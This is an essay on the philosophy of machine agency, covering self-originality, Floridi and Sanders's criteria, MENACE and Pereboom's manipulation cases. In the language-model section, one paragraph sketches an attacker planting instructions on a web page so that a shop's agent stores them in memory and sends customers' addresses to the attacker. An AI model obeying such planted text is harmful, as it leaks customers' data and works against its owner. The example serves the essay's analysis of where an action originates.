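# When is a system a moral actor? Self-originality, morally relevant consequences and responsibility for harm

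## What does the test say, and where does it come from?

A moral agent, in the usual philosophical sense, is a being that can act rightly or wrongly. Adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers have long disagreed about animals, small children and organisations, and since the early 2000s they have also had to consider machines. The work on machines belongs largely to machine ethics, a field that draws on philosophy, computer science and robotics. Researchers in the field ask whether machines can make moral decisions, how engineers might build machines that do, and whether anyone should. Under one test from this field, a system is a moral actor if its behaviour originates in the system itself and its actions have morally relevant consequences.

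A robot vacuum cleaner, running while its owner is at work, sucks up a ladybird in its path. In *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* ("Basic Questions of Machine Ethics"), the German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2018) argues that even a machine this simple faces moral decisions, such as whether to suck up the ladybird, chase it away or steer around it, and whether a spider deserves the same care. She considers the robot autonomous in a minimal sense because no person guides it, unlike a conventional vacuum cleaner. The decision is a moral one because it concerns whether one may kill animals for the sake of a clean floor.

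Misselhorn adds that ordinary vacuum robots cannot yet make this decision, but developers have started on a version of the Roomba with an ethics module that takes the lives of insects into account. The prototype has an optional "kill button" for spiders. If a person pushes a conventional vacuum cleaner over a ladybird, the person killed it. If the modified robot detects the ladybird and drives on regardless, there is at least a case for saying that the robot killed it. The standard robot is harder to classify. It steers itself but cannot treat a ladybird differently from a crumb, so it is unclear whether running one over is something morally significant that the robot did or merely something that happened to the ladybird.

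The same puzzle arises with machines that matter more to people. *Roboterethik* (Misselhorn 2019), a policy paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes systems for elderly care. Such a system needs a way to determine how insistently to remind a person to take medicine, how long to wait before alerting relatives if the person stops moving, and whether to monitor the person around the clock. Each choice trades the person's self-determination against health, privacy or the family's worries. With self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, such choices can determine whether people live or die.

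### Actions, agents and kinds of responsibility

If a draught slams a door on someone's finger, that is an event, but if an angry housemate slams it, that is an action, even though the injury may be identical. Philosophers of action try to explain this difference, and their accounts must cover a wide range of cases. A spider walking across a table seems to be doing something, unlike a leaf blowing across it, yet nobody supposes that the spider could explain its plans. At the other end of the range are people who know what they are doing and could defend it.

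The English word "agent" can mean either someone who acts or whatever produces an effect, as in "cleaning agent". *Verteilte Moral in Zeiten von KI* (Fritz and Brandt, 2019), an article on the moral significance of technical artefacts, begins with a small grey metal box from the diesel scandal. The box is the electronic control unit that governs, among other things, how much pollutant a diesel car emits. It plainly contributed to the harm, so it is an agent in the second sense, but showing that it acted would take a further argument.

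Moral agents are also distinct from moral patients, beings whose treatment matters for its own sake. Loh (2018), in *Verantwortung und Roboterethik*, divides robot ethics along this line. Some researchers ask whether robots are patients, with moral rights or a moral value of their own, and others ask whether robots are agents. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. On the living-room floor, the ladybird is the candidate patient and the robot is the candidate agent. Deciding that the robot is an agent would not settle whether someone could wrong it by kicking it. Misselhorn likewise treats it as a separate question whether machines that can make moral decisions have moral claims on people.

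"Responsible" also has several meanings. A storm is causally responsible for a fallen tree because it made the tree fall. A person is morally responsible for something if they are an appropriate target of praise or blame for it. This requires more than causation, which Misselhorn counts as only one condition of moral responsibility, alongside free will, intention and knowledge. Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and the law can place it on someone who did nothing blameworthy. Many legal systems make a dog's owner pay for a bite that the owner could not have prevented.

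Lawyers can therefore consider autonomous machines without first settling whether a machine can be guilty. In *Digital Personhood*, the legal scholar Gunther Teubner (2018) analyses software agents through three risks they create: the stand-alone "decisions" of the software, close cooperation between people and software, and the tight linking of computer systems with one another. When such a risk turns into damage, someone has to bear the cost, whatever philosophers conclude about blame. In the ladybird case, the robot is causally responsible for the death, but it does not follow that the robot is to blame or that anyone owes anything.

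### The two conditions

Stated as a definition, the combined test reads as follows. A system is a moral actor if and only if

1. it has self-originality, meaning that it is the source of its own behaviour; and
2. its actions have morally relevant consequences, meaning effects that are good or bad for beings or things that count morally.

The phrase "if and only if" means that each condition is necessary, so a system that fails either one is not a moral actor. It also means that the two together are sufficient, so a system that meets both is a moral actor even if it has no consciousness, no free will and no grasp of right and wrong.

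The self-originality requirement excludes tools and simple devices, however much good or harm they do. A digital watch that beeps when it is time for a heart pill may save its owner's life. That effect is morally relevant, but nothing in the episode originates with the watch, because the owner set the alarm and an engineer designed the mechanism that sounds it. A hammer and a conventional vacuum cleaner fail for the same reason.

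The consequence condition excludes systems whose behaviour affects nobody. A chess program arguably originates its moves, because its programmers usually play far worse than it does and cannot foresee which move it will make in a given position. But capturing a bishop injures nobody, so the program is not a moral actor.

Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, also concludes that a chess program is an agent but not a moral agent, though by a different standard. In her functional sense, a machine is a moral agent only if it can recognise and process the morally relevant aspects of a situation, and a chess program processes only chess. Under the combined test, the verdict depends instead on the program's effects in the world. Suppose a kidnapper promises to release a hostage if the program wins. Its moves now have grave consequences, though its code is unchanged.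 Read literally, the combined test makes the program a moral actor for the length of the game, but by Misselhorn's standard it is still not a moral agent.

The vacuum robot example shows how much depends on the first condition, that the system is the source of its behaviour. If a ladybird counts morally, even slightly, then its death is a morally relevant consequence of what the robot does. It is less clear whether the robot is the source of that behaviour. If it is enough that nobody is steering, the standard robot meets the condition and is a moral actor, even though it cannot decide whether to spare the ladybird. If the condition requires more than that, the robot may not meet it, and the ladybird's death would then be an accident.

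Neither condition is specific to machines. A cat that kills a bird, a three-year-old who throws a stone at another child and a company that empties its waste into a river all do harm, and each is arguably the source of what it does. The cat is perhaps the hardest case for the test, because it hunts without being programmed or instructed, yet few people think cats can do wrong.

### The origins of the test

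"Self-originality" translates the German *Selbstursprünglichkeit*, roughly the property of having one's origin in oneself. The word appears in *Ethik für künstliche intelligente Systeme* (Huber 2021), a set of lecture slides in which Stefan Huber of the Salzburg University of Applied Sciences summarises Misselhorn's 2018 book. On his reading, the book's central question is what counts as an action. Unlike animals and people, artificial systems have boundaries sharply defined by their architecture, were built by humans and have no needs of their own. Huber then names two dimensions of the capacity to act, rationality and the ability to initiate behaviour, and sums up genuine action as rationality plus self-originality.

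Rationality here concerns acting for reasons. Someone acts for a reason if she goes to the library because she wants to read a novel and believes the library has it, but not if she merely stumbles through the door. Self-originality concerns where the behaviour starts. Huber does not require agent causation, the ability to begin an action that nothing else has caused, and he remarks that it is unclear whether even humans can do this. Following Misselhorn, he takes his criteria for self-originality from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, who require interaction with the environment, adaptability and a certain independence from the environment.

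The pairing is older than the 2018 book. Liebetreu's (2023) Vienna master's thesis, *Die Utopie der Verantwortungszuschreibung in der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, quotes an English text from 2013 in which Misselhorn says that agents can act for reasons and are also, in some sense, "self-originating sources of their doings". The German noun closely matches that phrase. Misselhorn explains the phrase as meaning that external factors do not determine the agent's actions, that the actions involve some flexibility, or that the agent has them under control. These conditions are not equivalent, since a robot that turns in a random direction after bumping into a chair leg shows a little flexibility but hardly controls what it does.

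By 2022 Misselhorn had changed the labels again, sorting agents by their degree of intelligence and their degree of autonomy, where autonomy means only that a system operates without outside intervention. Whatever the labels, being the source of one's behaviour is half of an account of agency in general, and a further condition makes the agency moral. In the 2013 text that Liebetreu quotes, the agent's reasons must come from deliberation, which requires the ability to reflect on and adjust one's own mental states. In the 2022 essay, the agent must process moral information. Neither version makes consequences the deciding feature.

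A closer match for the consequence condition appears in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", a 2004 paper by Floridi and Sanders, who count an agent as moral if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. Huber reproduces a scale by the philosopher James Moor whose lowest step, the "ethical impact agent", covers things that produce moral consequences without acting at all. Huber's example is a speedometer. Two steps up is the "explicit ethical agent", which recognises morally relevant information and makes moral decisions. Huber puts the vacuum robot that refrains from killing on this step. The standard robot, which steers itself and registers nothing of moral interest, fits neither description well, but the combined test might admit machines like it.

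The combined test joins self-originality, one half of Misselhorn's analysis of action, to a condition much like Floridi and Sanders's, and leaves out the other half, rationality. Misselhorn also treats agency as a matter of degree, with room for various animals, humans, groups and some artificial systems at different levels, whereas a system either passes the combined test or fails it. Web searches for "self-originality" and *Selbstursprünglichkeit* turn up the two parts separately but no publication that joins them in this form. The combined test therefore has no known author, and it would be a mistake to credit it to Misselhorn or to Floridi and Sanders.

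The difference matters because Misselhorn firmly limits her own claim. *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity* (Noller, 2022), a reply to her work, presents her position as a middle way. Machines may acquire the ability to make moral decisions and act on them "in a functional sense", but they cannot acquire consciousness or free will. Misselhorn considers both necessary for moral responsibility, so her artificial moral agents bear none. She calls "agency without responsibility" the central mark of AI systems.

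Liebetreu points out that the philosopher John Sullins makes responsibility a requirement for a robot to be a moral agent, although the robot need only behave as if it understood its responsibility to others. Floridi and Sanders have no such requirement, and neither does the combined test. A verdict that the vacuum robot is a moral actor, or that a care system is one when it fails to call for help, therefore leaves open whether it is the one to blame.

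## When does behaviour originate in the system itself?

The idea that an action must begin in whoever performs it goes back at least to Aristotle, in the fourth century BC. He writes in Book III, chapter 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that something happens by force when its origin lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing to it, as when the wind or captors carry a man off. He calls an act voluntary when its origin lies in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances, such as whom he is striking and with what.

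Outside pressure alone does not move the origin of an act outside the agent. Aristotle considers a ship's captain who throws the cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody throws goods away for its own sake, but the captain moves his own limbs and could have kept the cargo, so Aristotle counts the act as closer to voluntary than to forced. He also allows that children and animals act voluntarily, though he denies that animals make deliberate choices. A cat stalking a bird can therefore have the origin of its movement in itself without choosing deliberately.

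Self-originality keeps Aristotle's requirement about origin but drops his requirement about knowledge. The origin requirement is hard to apply to machines because, for Aristotle, desire is what starts an animal moving. If a vacuum robot rolls off the top stair without being pushed, the cause of the fall is in some sense inside the robot, but the cause of an alarm clock's ringing is also inside the clock. Distinguishing the two machines requires criteria that do not depend on desire.

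### States and rules

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, offer such criteria. They treat anything that changes as a transition system, meaning a set of possible states together with rules that take the system from one state to the next. A lift's state might be "second floor, doors shut", and one of its rules might send it up when someone presses 5. In their account, a transition system is an agent if it has three properties:

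- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other, and the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: the system can also change its state without a stimulus, through an internal transition. It therefore needs at least two states.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the transition rules themselves.

Let *s* be the system's present state, *i* the input it receives and *f* its rule, so that its next state is *f*(*s*, *i*). In an interactive system, different inputs can lead to different next states. An autonomous system sometimes moves to a new state without any input. In an adaptive system, experience replaces *f* with another rule *g*.

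A lift that comes when someone presses the button is interactive. If it returns to the ground floor after standing idle for five minutes, it is also autonomous in this limited sense. It becomes adaptive only if, say, a record of past calls leads it to start waiting on the upper floors at five o'clock, when people go home.

Floridi and Sanders need all of this because a simpler description, on which an agent is anything that starts a change or exerts power on something else, would count earthquakes as agents. An ordinary hospital thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heating, so it is interactive but nothing more. They imagine a future thermostat that also monitors the patients and regulates its own operating criteria, and they count it as an agent. They also count companies, because a company deals with its employees and other firms, makes changes that it decides on internally,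 and revises its strategies.

The ladybird example left the status of the standard vacuum robot in doubt, and the answer depends on the model. A robot that only turns in a new direction after each bump never changes its rules, so it lacks self-originality and fails the combined test. A robot that learns the floor plan and stops getting stuck under the same sofa has a better claim to self-originality, at least from its owner's point of view.

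### Levels of abstraction

The owner's point of view matters because any claim about a change of state depends on which features someone is tracking. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) makes this precise. An observable is a variable with a declared range of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system the variable represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

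One of their examples is a traffic light. For a driver in Rome, a single observable with the values red, amber and green is enough. In Oxford the light also shows red and amber together for part of the cycle, so the observable needs a fourth value. An engineer building the light needs a numerical wavelength. Each description is true but leaves out things that another includes. A level is higher, or more abstract, when it leaves out observables that a lower one contains.

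Whether something is an agent can depend on the level at which it is observed. Someone who watches a rock for ten seconds from ten metres away does not see it interact with anything, but over a long enough period it visibly erodes. Someone who records a car's speed but ignores the accelerator sees the car reach 60 miles an hour by an internal transition. If they also record the pedal's position, the same acceleration is a response to the driver's foot.

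The same applies to learning software. A user who sees only its inputs and outputs finds it interactive, autonomous and adaptive. A programmer who reads the code sees it following fixed rules, and Floridi and Sanders conclude that at the programmer's level it is not adaptive and so not an agent. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same program is an agent without either being mistaken about the program.

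### A machine made of matchboxes

Their main illustration is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which the British computer scientist Donald Michie built in the early 1960s to study learning by trial and error. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes 287 matchboxes, one for each essentially different position that the opening player can face in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Each box contains coloured beads, with each colour standing for a square. To get the machine's move, a person finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition at the front catches one bead, and the bead's colour determines the move.

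The box for the empty board needs only three colours, because all corners are equivalent by symmetry and so are all sides. White stands for a corner, lilac for a side and gold for the centre. There are four beads of each, so the chance of a corner opening is 4/12, or 33 per cent. After the game, the operator changes the contents of every box that the machine used. A win earns three extra beads of the colour played, a draw earns one, and a defeat costs the bead that came out. If MENACE opened in the corner, its chance of doing so again becomes

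- 7/15, or 47 per cent, after a win;
- 5/13, or 38 per cent, after a draw;
- 3/11, or 27 per cent, after a defeat.

A second win with the same opening raises the chance that the machine will play it again from 7/15 to 10/18, or 56 per cent. Boxes for later positions start with fewer beads of each colour: three for the machine's second turn, two for its third and one for its fourth. *Menace*, an article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, gives the same figures for the early boxes. When a box holds one bead for each of three moves, a single win raises a move's chance from 1/3 to 4/6, and a single defeat removes the move for good. Michie wanted this difference because a move near the end of a game probably affects the result more than the opening does.

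Floridi and Sanders examine MENACE at three levels of abstraction, and it qualifies as an agent at only one of them.

| What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board, move by move, in one game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A long series of games and their results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The series, plus the boxes, beads and operating instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

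MENACE is clearly interactive, since its move depends on where the opponent has played. Its autonomy is more doubtful. Floridi and Sanders define autonomy as changing state without a stimulus, but apart from the opening move, MENACE plays only after its opponent has played, and even then someone has to shake the matchboxes. Floridi and Sanders still consider it autonomous at the level of a single game, where its choice looks undetermined because the beads are out of sight. Michie's later version, a program for the Pegasus 2 computer, is a better candidate for autonomy because it played both sides by itself at about a game a second.

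Whether the player is judged adaptable depends on whether the observer can see the beads. Someone who sees only the results of a tournament notices that the player used to open in the corner a third of the time and now does so almost half the time, and concludes that its rule has changed. An observer who can look into the box finds that the player has followed one rule throughout, which is to draw a bead at random and adjust the contents after the game. The chance of a corner opening is now 7/15 because the same rule is being applied to new contents.

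This makes adaptability depend partly on how we describe the system. We can treat the bead counts as part of the state *s*, in which case *f* never changes, or as part of the rule, in which case every game produces a new *f*. The physical event is the same under either description, since a hand drops three white beads into a box. Floridi and Sanders remark that if a system stores its rules in its visible internal state, adaptability follows from the other two properties. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that MENACE stops being adaptive once the beads are visible. A more robust criterion would be whether past interactions make a lasting difference to how the system responds. MENACE meets this criterion whether or not the beads are visible.

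### Randomness, secrecy and control

Huber's slides put a tick beside interactivity and adaptability but a question mark beside independence from the environment. Huber adds that a machine can seem independent simply by being unpredictable, either because it uses a random procedure or because nobody can explain how it works.

Suppose an engineer fits a vacuum robot with a Geiger counter and a speck of radioactive material, so that it turns left or right depending on when an atom decays. Nobody can predict its path, and nothing outside the robot makes it turn left, but nothing about the robot explains the turn either. If it turns left and runs over a ladybird, the atom's decay is a poor reason to attribute the death to the robot.

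MENACE, which also draws its moves at random, shows that a system can become more predictable and more self-original at the same time. Each opening has the same chance at the start, but the draws become less random as MENACE learns. Once nine-tenths of the beads in the first box are white, an observer can predict a corner opening fairly safely. It is also more plausible than before to call that opening MENACE's own, because the proportion of white beads records how its own games went.

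Hidden workings are no better a guide than chance to whether behaviour originates in the system. Floridi and Sanders describe watching a chess game while seeing only which column each piece is in. Whether a move captures a piece then looks like luck, although the players chose every move. In the late eighteenth century, European audiences watched the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet with a life-sized figure that played strong chess because a human player was hidden inside. The Turk answered its opponents' moves and varied its play, and nothing the audience could see would have ruled out learning. To the audience, it could have met all three criteria, even though its moves originated with the hidden player.

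Misselhorn's reading of autonomy excludes both the Turk and the robot with the Geiger counter. As Loh reports it, one can speak meaningfully of autonomy only if internal factors determine an agent's actions and the agent has some control over those factors. Autonomy on this view is a form of determination by the agent. The Turk fails because the player was not part of the machine. The robot fails because, although the decaying atom is inside it, it has no control over the atom.

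Controlling the factors behind one's behaviour takes more than controlling one's surroundings. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by correcting its own output, but it cannot change the setting. A woman who notices that she snaps at colleagues when she is hungry, and starts eating breakfast, has changed one of the causes of her conduct. MENACE is closer to the thermostat, because its beads determine the odds of each move but only the operator adds or removes them. It can therefore count as an agent for Floridi and Sanders, given a suitable level of abstraction, but it barely counts as one on Misselhorn's account.

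Self-originality does not require an uncaused action. The woman's decision to eat breakfast may have causes going back to her childhood, but it is still hers because those causes worked through what she noticed and cared about. She would have no more control over an uncaused decision than the robot has over the atom. Floridi and Sanders use a practical test, which is whether the agent could have acted differently if it had chosen differently. They also argue that artificial agents are free because they are non-deterministic. This argument is weaker, because the agents may only appear non-deterministic given what the observer can see. Misselhorn considers it secondary whether an agent got its reasons from upbringing or from programming, though critics object that a machine's programmers are the true origin of what it does.

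### Four kinds of autonomy, and degrees of it

"Autonomy" covers several abilities. Huber and Loh both draw on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguishes personal, moral, rational and agential autonomy. As Loh explains them, personal autonomy is the capacity to set one's own values, goals and ultimate ends. Moral autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's own principles and ethical convictions. Rational autonomy is acting on the weightiest reasons, and agential autonomy is behaving in a way that external factors do not completely determine.

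A surgeon who leaves a city hospital for a village clinic can show four kinds of autonomy. She shows personal autonomy when she decides what she wants her life to be for, and moral autonomy when she asks whether her principles about duty to the poor stand up to scrutiny. If the reasons for going are stronger than the reasons for staying, and she goes because of them, she shows rational autonomy. Walking into the clinic takes only agential autonomy, which the cat and the spider also have.

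Of Darwall's four kinds of autonomy, Huber classes personal, moral and rational autonomy together as acting for reasons, which leaves agential autonomy as the closest to self-originality. Loh expects personal and moral autonomy to remain human for a long time but thinks machines can have functional equivalents of rational autonomy, because an algorithm can represent the weightiest reasons, and of agential autonomy, because a machine can change its internal states without an external stimulus. Floridi and Sanders define their autonomy criterion in almost the same words as this account of agential autonomy. The combined test therefore requires the least demanding of the four kinds and leaves open whether a moral actor must also act for moral reasons.

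Even that kind comes in degrees, as agency in general does for Misselhorn. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes two levels of autonomy. A system has minimal autonomy if it can set itself in motion, as animals can and a television cannot. It has a high level if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its makers or genes supplied, because built-in behaviour remains largely under the designer's control. Dung rates cats as highly autonomous even though they are born with many instincts, because they develop new preferences over their lives and behave in ways that are not stereotyped.

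The robot Cog falls somewhere between the cat and the vacuum robot that turns at random. Loh recounts how Cog, after several attempts, began pushing a toy car only from the front or the back, because the car did not roll when pushed from the side. Nobody had programmed it to do this. However, the combined test allows only a yes or a no, and it does not specify how much learning or control is enough. Defenders of the test must either choose a cut-off, as the law does when it makes people adults at eighteen, or accept that being a moral actor is a matter of degree.

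### Does the choice of level make the verdict arbitrary?

Many useful concepts have blurred edges, so the test can admit of degrees without much harm. Its dependence on a level of abstraction seems a more serious problem. If a manufacturer published the code of its learning vacuum robot, customers who read it would find fixed rules, and the robot would no longer count as an agent for them, even though the code had not changed. Whether the robot killed the ladybird should not depend on whether the manufacturer publishes its code. The method can also serve different purposes. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* uses levels of abstraction to include machines among moral agents, whereas *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show how computers differ from human moral agents.

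Floridi and Sanders answer that their position is pluralist but not relativist. Some levels of abstraction are better than others, even when each is stated explicitly. One can compare them by how well they cohere with one another, how fully they use the same data, and how well they meet the explanatory and predictive demands of the task. For example, someone buying wine needs to know the price and the vintage, so a list of observables that omitted them would be a bad list for that purpose, however carefully defined.

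This answers the charge that any level will do, but it does not secure the verdicts Floridi and Sanders want. If a good level makes full use of the data, the observer who can see MENACE's beads has the better one, and Floridi and Sanders say MENACE is not an agent at that level. Their treatment of a swinging pendulum is even more awkward. They call it autonomous when gravity and air resistance are left out, adaptive when air resistance is included, and interactive when the observer also records the whistling sound it makes in the air. They do not say that it loses any of these properties as details are added, so a whistling pendulum seems to have all three.

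The observer's question can narrow the choice of level. To find out where behaviour comes from, an observer has to include any known outside cause that is steering it, such as gravity for the pendulum, the driver's foot for the car and the hidden player for the Turk. The pendulum, the car and the Turk then no longer look like the sources of their own movements. The observer need not divide the system into its smallest parts, because at that level a human being is a mass of cells following chemical rules, and nobody originates anything. Floridi and Sanders do not state this restriction, but it fits their demand that a level should suit its purpose. Under this restriction, publishing the robot's code would not change whether the robot originates its behaviour, because the code is part of the robot whether or not customers can read it.

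### Language-model agents

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools, so it can search the web, edit files or run other programs, and each result becomes part of the text it works from. Dung gives ChatGPT as an example of a system without even minimal autonomy, because it starts acting only when someone prompts it. That description fits a simple chatbot, but by 2026 agents could work for hours on a single instruction or start on a schedule.

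Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent to keep the shop's software running overnight. The agent reads error reports, changes the code and tests the changes, so it is plainly interactive. It is also autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, more clearly than MENACE is. Each fragment the model produces is added to the text from which it computes the next, so its state changes thousands of times between test results. The owner gave the instruction, but the agent carries it out, just as a night watchman working on instructions walks the rounds himself.

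Most such systems pick each fragment partly by chance. This randomness doesn't make them more self-original, for the same reason that the Geiger counter didn't make the vacuum robot more so. If an engineer sets the model to always pick the most probable fragment, its output becomes much more repeatable, but the agent is no less the source of its repairs.

Adaptability is the difficult criterion, because whether the agent meets it depends on which changes count. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine which fragments are probable, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. Suppose a test fails because the shop's database is not running. The agent starts the database, and for the rest of the night it checks the database before every test. The owner would say that the agent has learned something, while an engineer would say that a fixed function has received a longer text.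 The disagreement over MENACE's beads is the same, except that the beads stay in their boxes after the game, whereas an agent without a memory loses the text when the session ends and makes the same mistake the next night.

Many agents therefore have a memory, often a file of notes that the system loads at the start of each session. If the agent writes "start the database before testing", the lesson carries over to later sessions, although no weight has changed. The notes serve the same purpose as MENACE's beads, but the agent writes them itself, whereas MENACE needed an operator. It can also delete a note that turns out to be wrong. This gives it a little of the control that Misselhorn requires over the internal factors that determine its behaviour. It also meets the sturdier version of adaptability with its weights frozen.

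Outsiders can also influence an agent through its memory. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page in the hope that an agent will read them and store them in its notes. If the shop's agent later follows those instructions and sends customers' addresses to the attacker, a description that omits the attacker has the same defect as the audience's view of the Turk. The agent still produced the message, but there is much less reason to call it the origin of the leak than to call it the origin of an ordinary repair.

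Continued training changes the weights themselves. A developer may collect records of past sessions, train the model further on some of them and release a new version. Interactions have then helped to replace one rule with another, which meets the adaptability criterion even for an engineer who can see the weights. But the developer chose the records and decided what the training would reward. It is also unclear which system has adapted. Thousands of agents can run on one set of weights, and the agent in the shop may change overnight because of sessions it took no part in. In that case, the model line has adapted and the individual agent has received the result.

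Some research systems come closer to learning on their own account by writing their own training examples and updating their weights from them. An engineer who includes the training procedure among the observables will still find a fixed procedure that updates numbers, as an observer of MENACE did in 1961. Whether the weights change is therefore a poor test of whether an agent is the source of its behaviour. It matters more whether the agent's own history has a lasting effect on what it does, and how far the agent can correct that effect. By this measure, an agent that keeps and revises its own notes has some self-originality, much more than a robot that turns at random but less than a cat, which acquires preferences that nobody gave it.

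## Can something built and trained by others be the origin of its actions?

An agent that keeps and revises its own notes still runs on a model that a company trained for the company's purposes. It is natural to conclude that whatever the agent does comes from the company. Stated for built systems in general, the objection is:

1. People outside the system chose its goals and rules, or chose the procedure that produced them.
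2. Together with the inputs that the system receives, its goals and rules settle what it does.
3. If other people chose what settles a system's behaviour, the behaviour originates with them and not with the system.
4. So the behaviour of a built system originates with its makers.

If this is right, no built system has self-originality, so none can pass the combined test for being a moral actor. The first two premises are fairly safe, at least for a system that doesn't use chance. The third is disputed, and it is hard to apply to machines without also applying it to people. Nobody chooses their own genes, parents or first language, and parents make many choices for their children.

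### Chess, Go and prediction

Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, replies with the example of the chess program that outplays its programmers, and a stronger example from the board game Go. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo on records of human games, but gave the later AlphaGo Zero only the rules and let it improve by playing against itself. Another program, MuZero, learned several board games without anyone teaching it the rules. In Misselhorn's view, the programmers supply decision procedures, and the system then makes effective decisions by itself. Because people can neither predict nor control each move, she thinks it makes sense to call such a system an agent.

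However, a pocket calculator also outdoes its makers, none of whom could multiply 48,613 by 7,929 at a glance. Few people would call the calculator the origin of its answer, which doesn't depend on the calculator's history. A traditional chess program, which searches through positions and scores them by a formula that a programmer wrote, is closer to the calculator than Misselhorn allows. AlphaGo Zero is a better example because its settings record the games it played, much as the beads in MENACE do, and its makers gave it no examples of good play. Its learning is better evidence of self-originality than its strength or its ability to surprise people.

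Misselhorn concedes that unpredictability is "an epistemic point" because it concerns what people know, and the software determines the move whether or not anyone can predict it. She answers that the same would be true of humans if determinism held, meaning that at every moment only one future was physically possible. Human behaviour would then follow from the laws of nature even though no one could predict it, and she sees no reason in that to deny that humans are agents.

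This answer is sound up to a point, but it makes unpredictability irrelevant. If neuroscientists learned to predict what a woman will order for lunch, she would still be the one who ordered it. Hooker (2018) takes the same view in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* of a household robot whose owner knows its programming well enough to deduce everything it will do. The robot leaves the dishes unwashed, and when the owner asks why, it replies that its mechanic found rust in its joints and advised it to avoid water until someone applies a coating. Hooker argues that if conversations like this work routinely, the owner can reasonably explain the robot's behaviour by its reasons as well as by its circuits, and the robot counts as an agent.

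The philosopher Christian List reaches a similar result about free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he sets three conditions: the system acts on goals and something like beliefs, it has alternatives to choose from, and those goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. The system doesn't have to be unpredictable or to have controlled everything that made it what it is.

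Unlike the woman in Misselhorn's comparison, a chess program was made to serve someone's purposes. Its makers arranged for it to play chess, whereas the laws of nature have no purposes, and in an ordinary deterministic world nobody arranged the woman's brain so that she would order soup. An objector can therefore accept that an agent whose actions are caused can still be their origin, but deny this of an agent designed for another person's purposes. Philosophers of free will have examined this possibility through stories about designed human beings.

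### Plum's four histories

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom devised the best known of these stories to attack compatibilism, the view that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if determinism is true. A man called Plum kills White for selfish reasons. In every version Plum thinks the matter over, endorses the desire he acts on and has a general ability to act on moral reasons. No irresistible urge drives him. Only the history behind his selfish reasoning varies:

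- Case 1: neuroscientists manipulate his brain by remote control and make his reasoning selfish just before he decides.
- Case 2: neuroscientists program his brain at the beginning of his life so that he will often reason selfishly, and in these circumstances the programming leads to the murder.
- Case 3: his household and community train him rigorously in selfish reasoning while he is too young to prevent it.
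- Case 4: he has a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom expects most people to excuse Plum in Case 1. He argues that no difference between one case and the next is relevant to responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases.

Pereboom's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which the combined test does not require. It bears on self-originality because he explains the verdicts by where the decision comes from. But someone can be the origin of an action without being morally responsible for it. Someone who excuses Plum in Case 3 because of his terrible childhood would probably still say that Plum, not his parents, killed White.

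A remote-controlled robot is the machine equivalent of Case 1. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* distinguishes such a machine from one like Plum in Case 2. It makes sense to regard an android as a mere object while a programmer operates it. But if she stores instructions in it and has nothing more to do with it, and it still behaves exactly like a human person, there is no reason to regard it as a mere object.

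Matheson (2012), in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Machines*, finds a further ambiguity in Case 2. Bert is "strongly" programmed to be selfish. Whenever he is about to have an unselfish thought, the programming replaces it. Cathy is "weakly" programmed: the programmers arrange her brain early in life to resemble that of a child who later grew up selfish, and then leave her alone. Cathy takes part in her own development, and a kind friend might still change her. Matheson argues that manipulation removes responsibility only when it overrides something in the agent's character, as Bert's programming does. Cathy's programming doesn't override her character, because it gives her the one she starts with.

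He infers that an android built to resemble a human could be morally responsible, because its programming would be weak. The distinction also applies to simpler systems. If a shop puts a filter on its software agent that deletes any sentence recommending a competitor, the filter overrides the agent much as the programming overrides Bert. Training by the developer that makes the agent less inclined to recommend competitors does not override it.

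Matheson suspects that people who excuse Cathy are tacitly imagining a soul that the programming suppresses. A simpler explanation is that they object to the programmers having planned how she would turn out. That objection doesn't assume a soul, and it applies directly to machines.

### Ernie and the goddess

Another American philosopher, Alfred Mele, tells a story in which planning is all that remains. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she can work out which fertilised egg, or zygote, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote in a woman's womb and never intervenes again. The man, Ernie, is mentally healthy and "ideally self-controlled", in Mele's words, which Fischer (2011) quotes in *The Zygote Argument Remixed*. At thirty,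 Ernie deliberates carefully and does what Diana had planned. The argument then runs:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. There is no significant difference between the way his zygote came to exist and the way any normal human zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So in a deterministic universe nobody is free or morally responsible.

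Mele does not commit himself to the first premise. Compatibilists can reject it, since Ernie deliberates as well as anyone and nobody interferes with him. They can also reject the second by arguing that Diana chose Ernie's act, whereas no one chose the acts of ordinary people. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, examines four readings of the argument and concludes that none threatens compatibilism.

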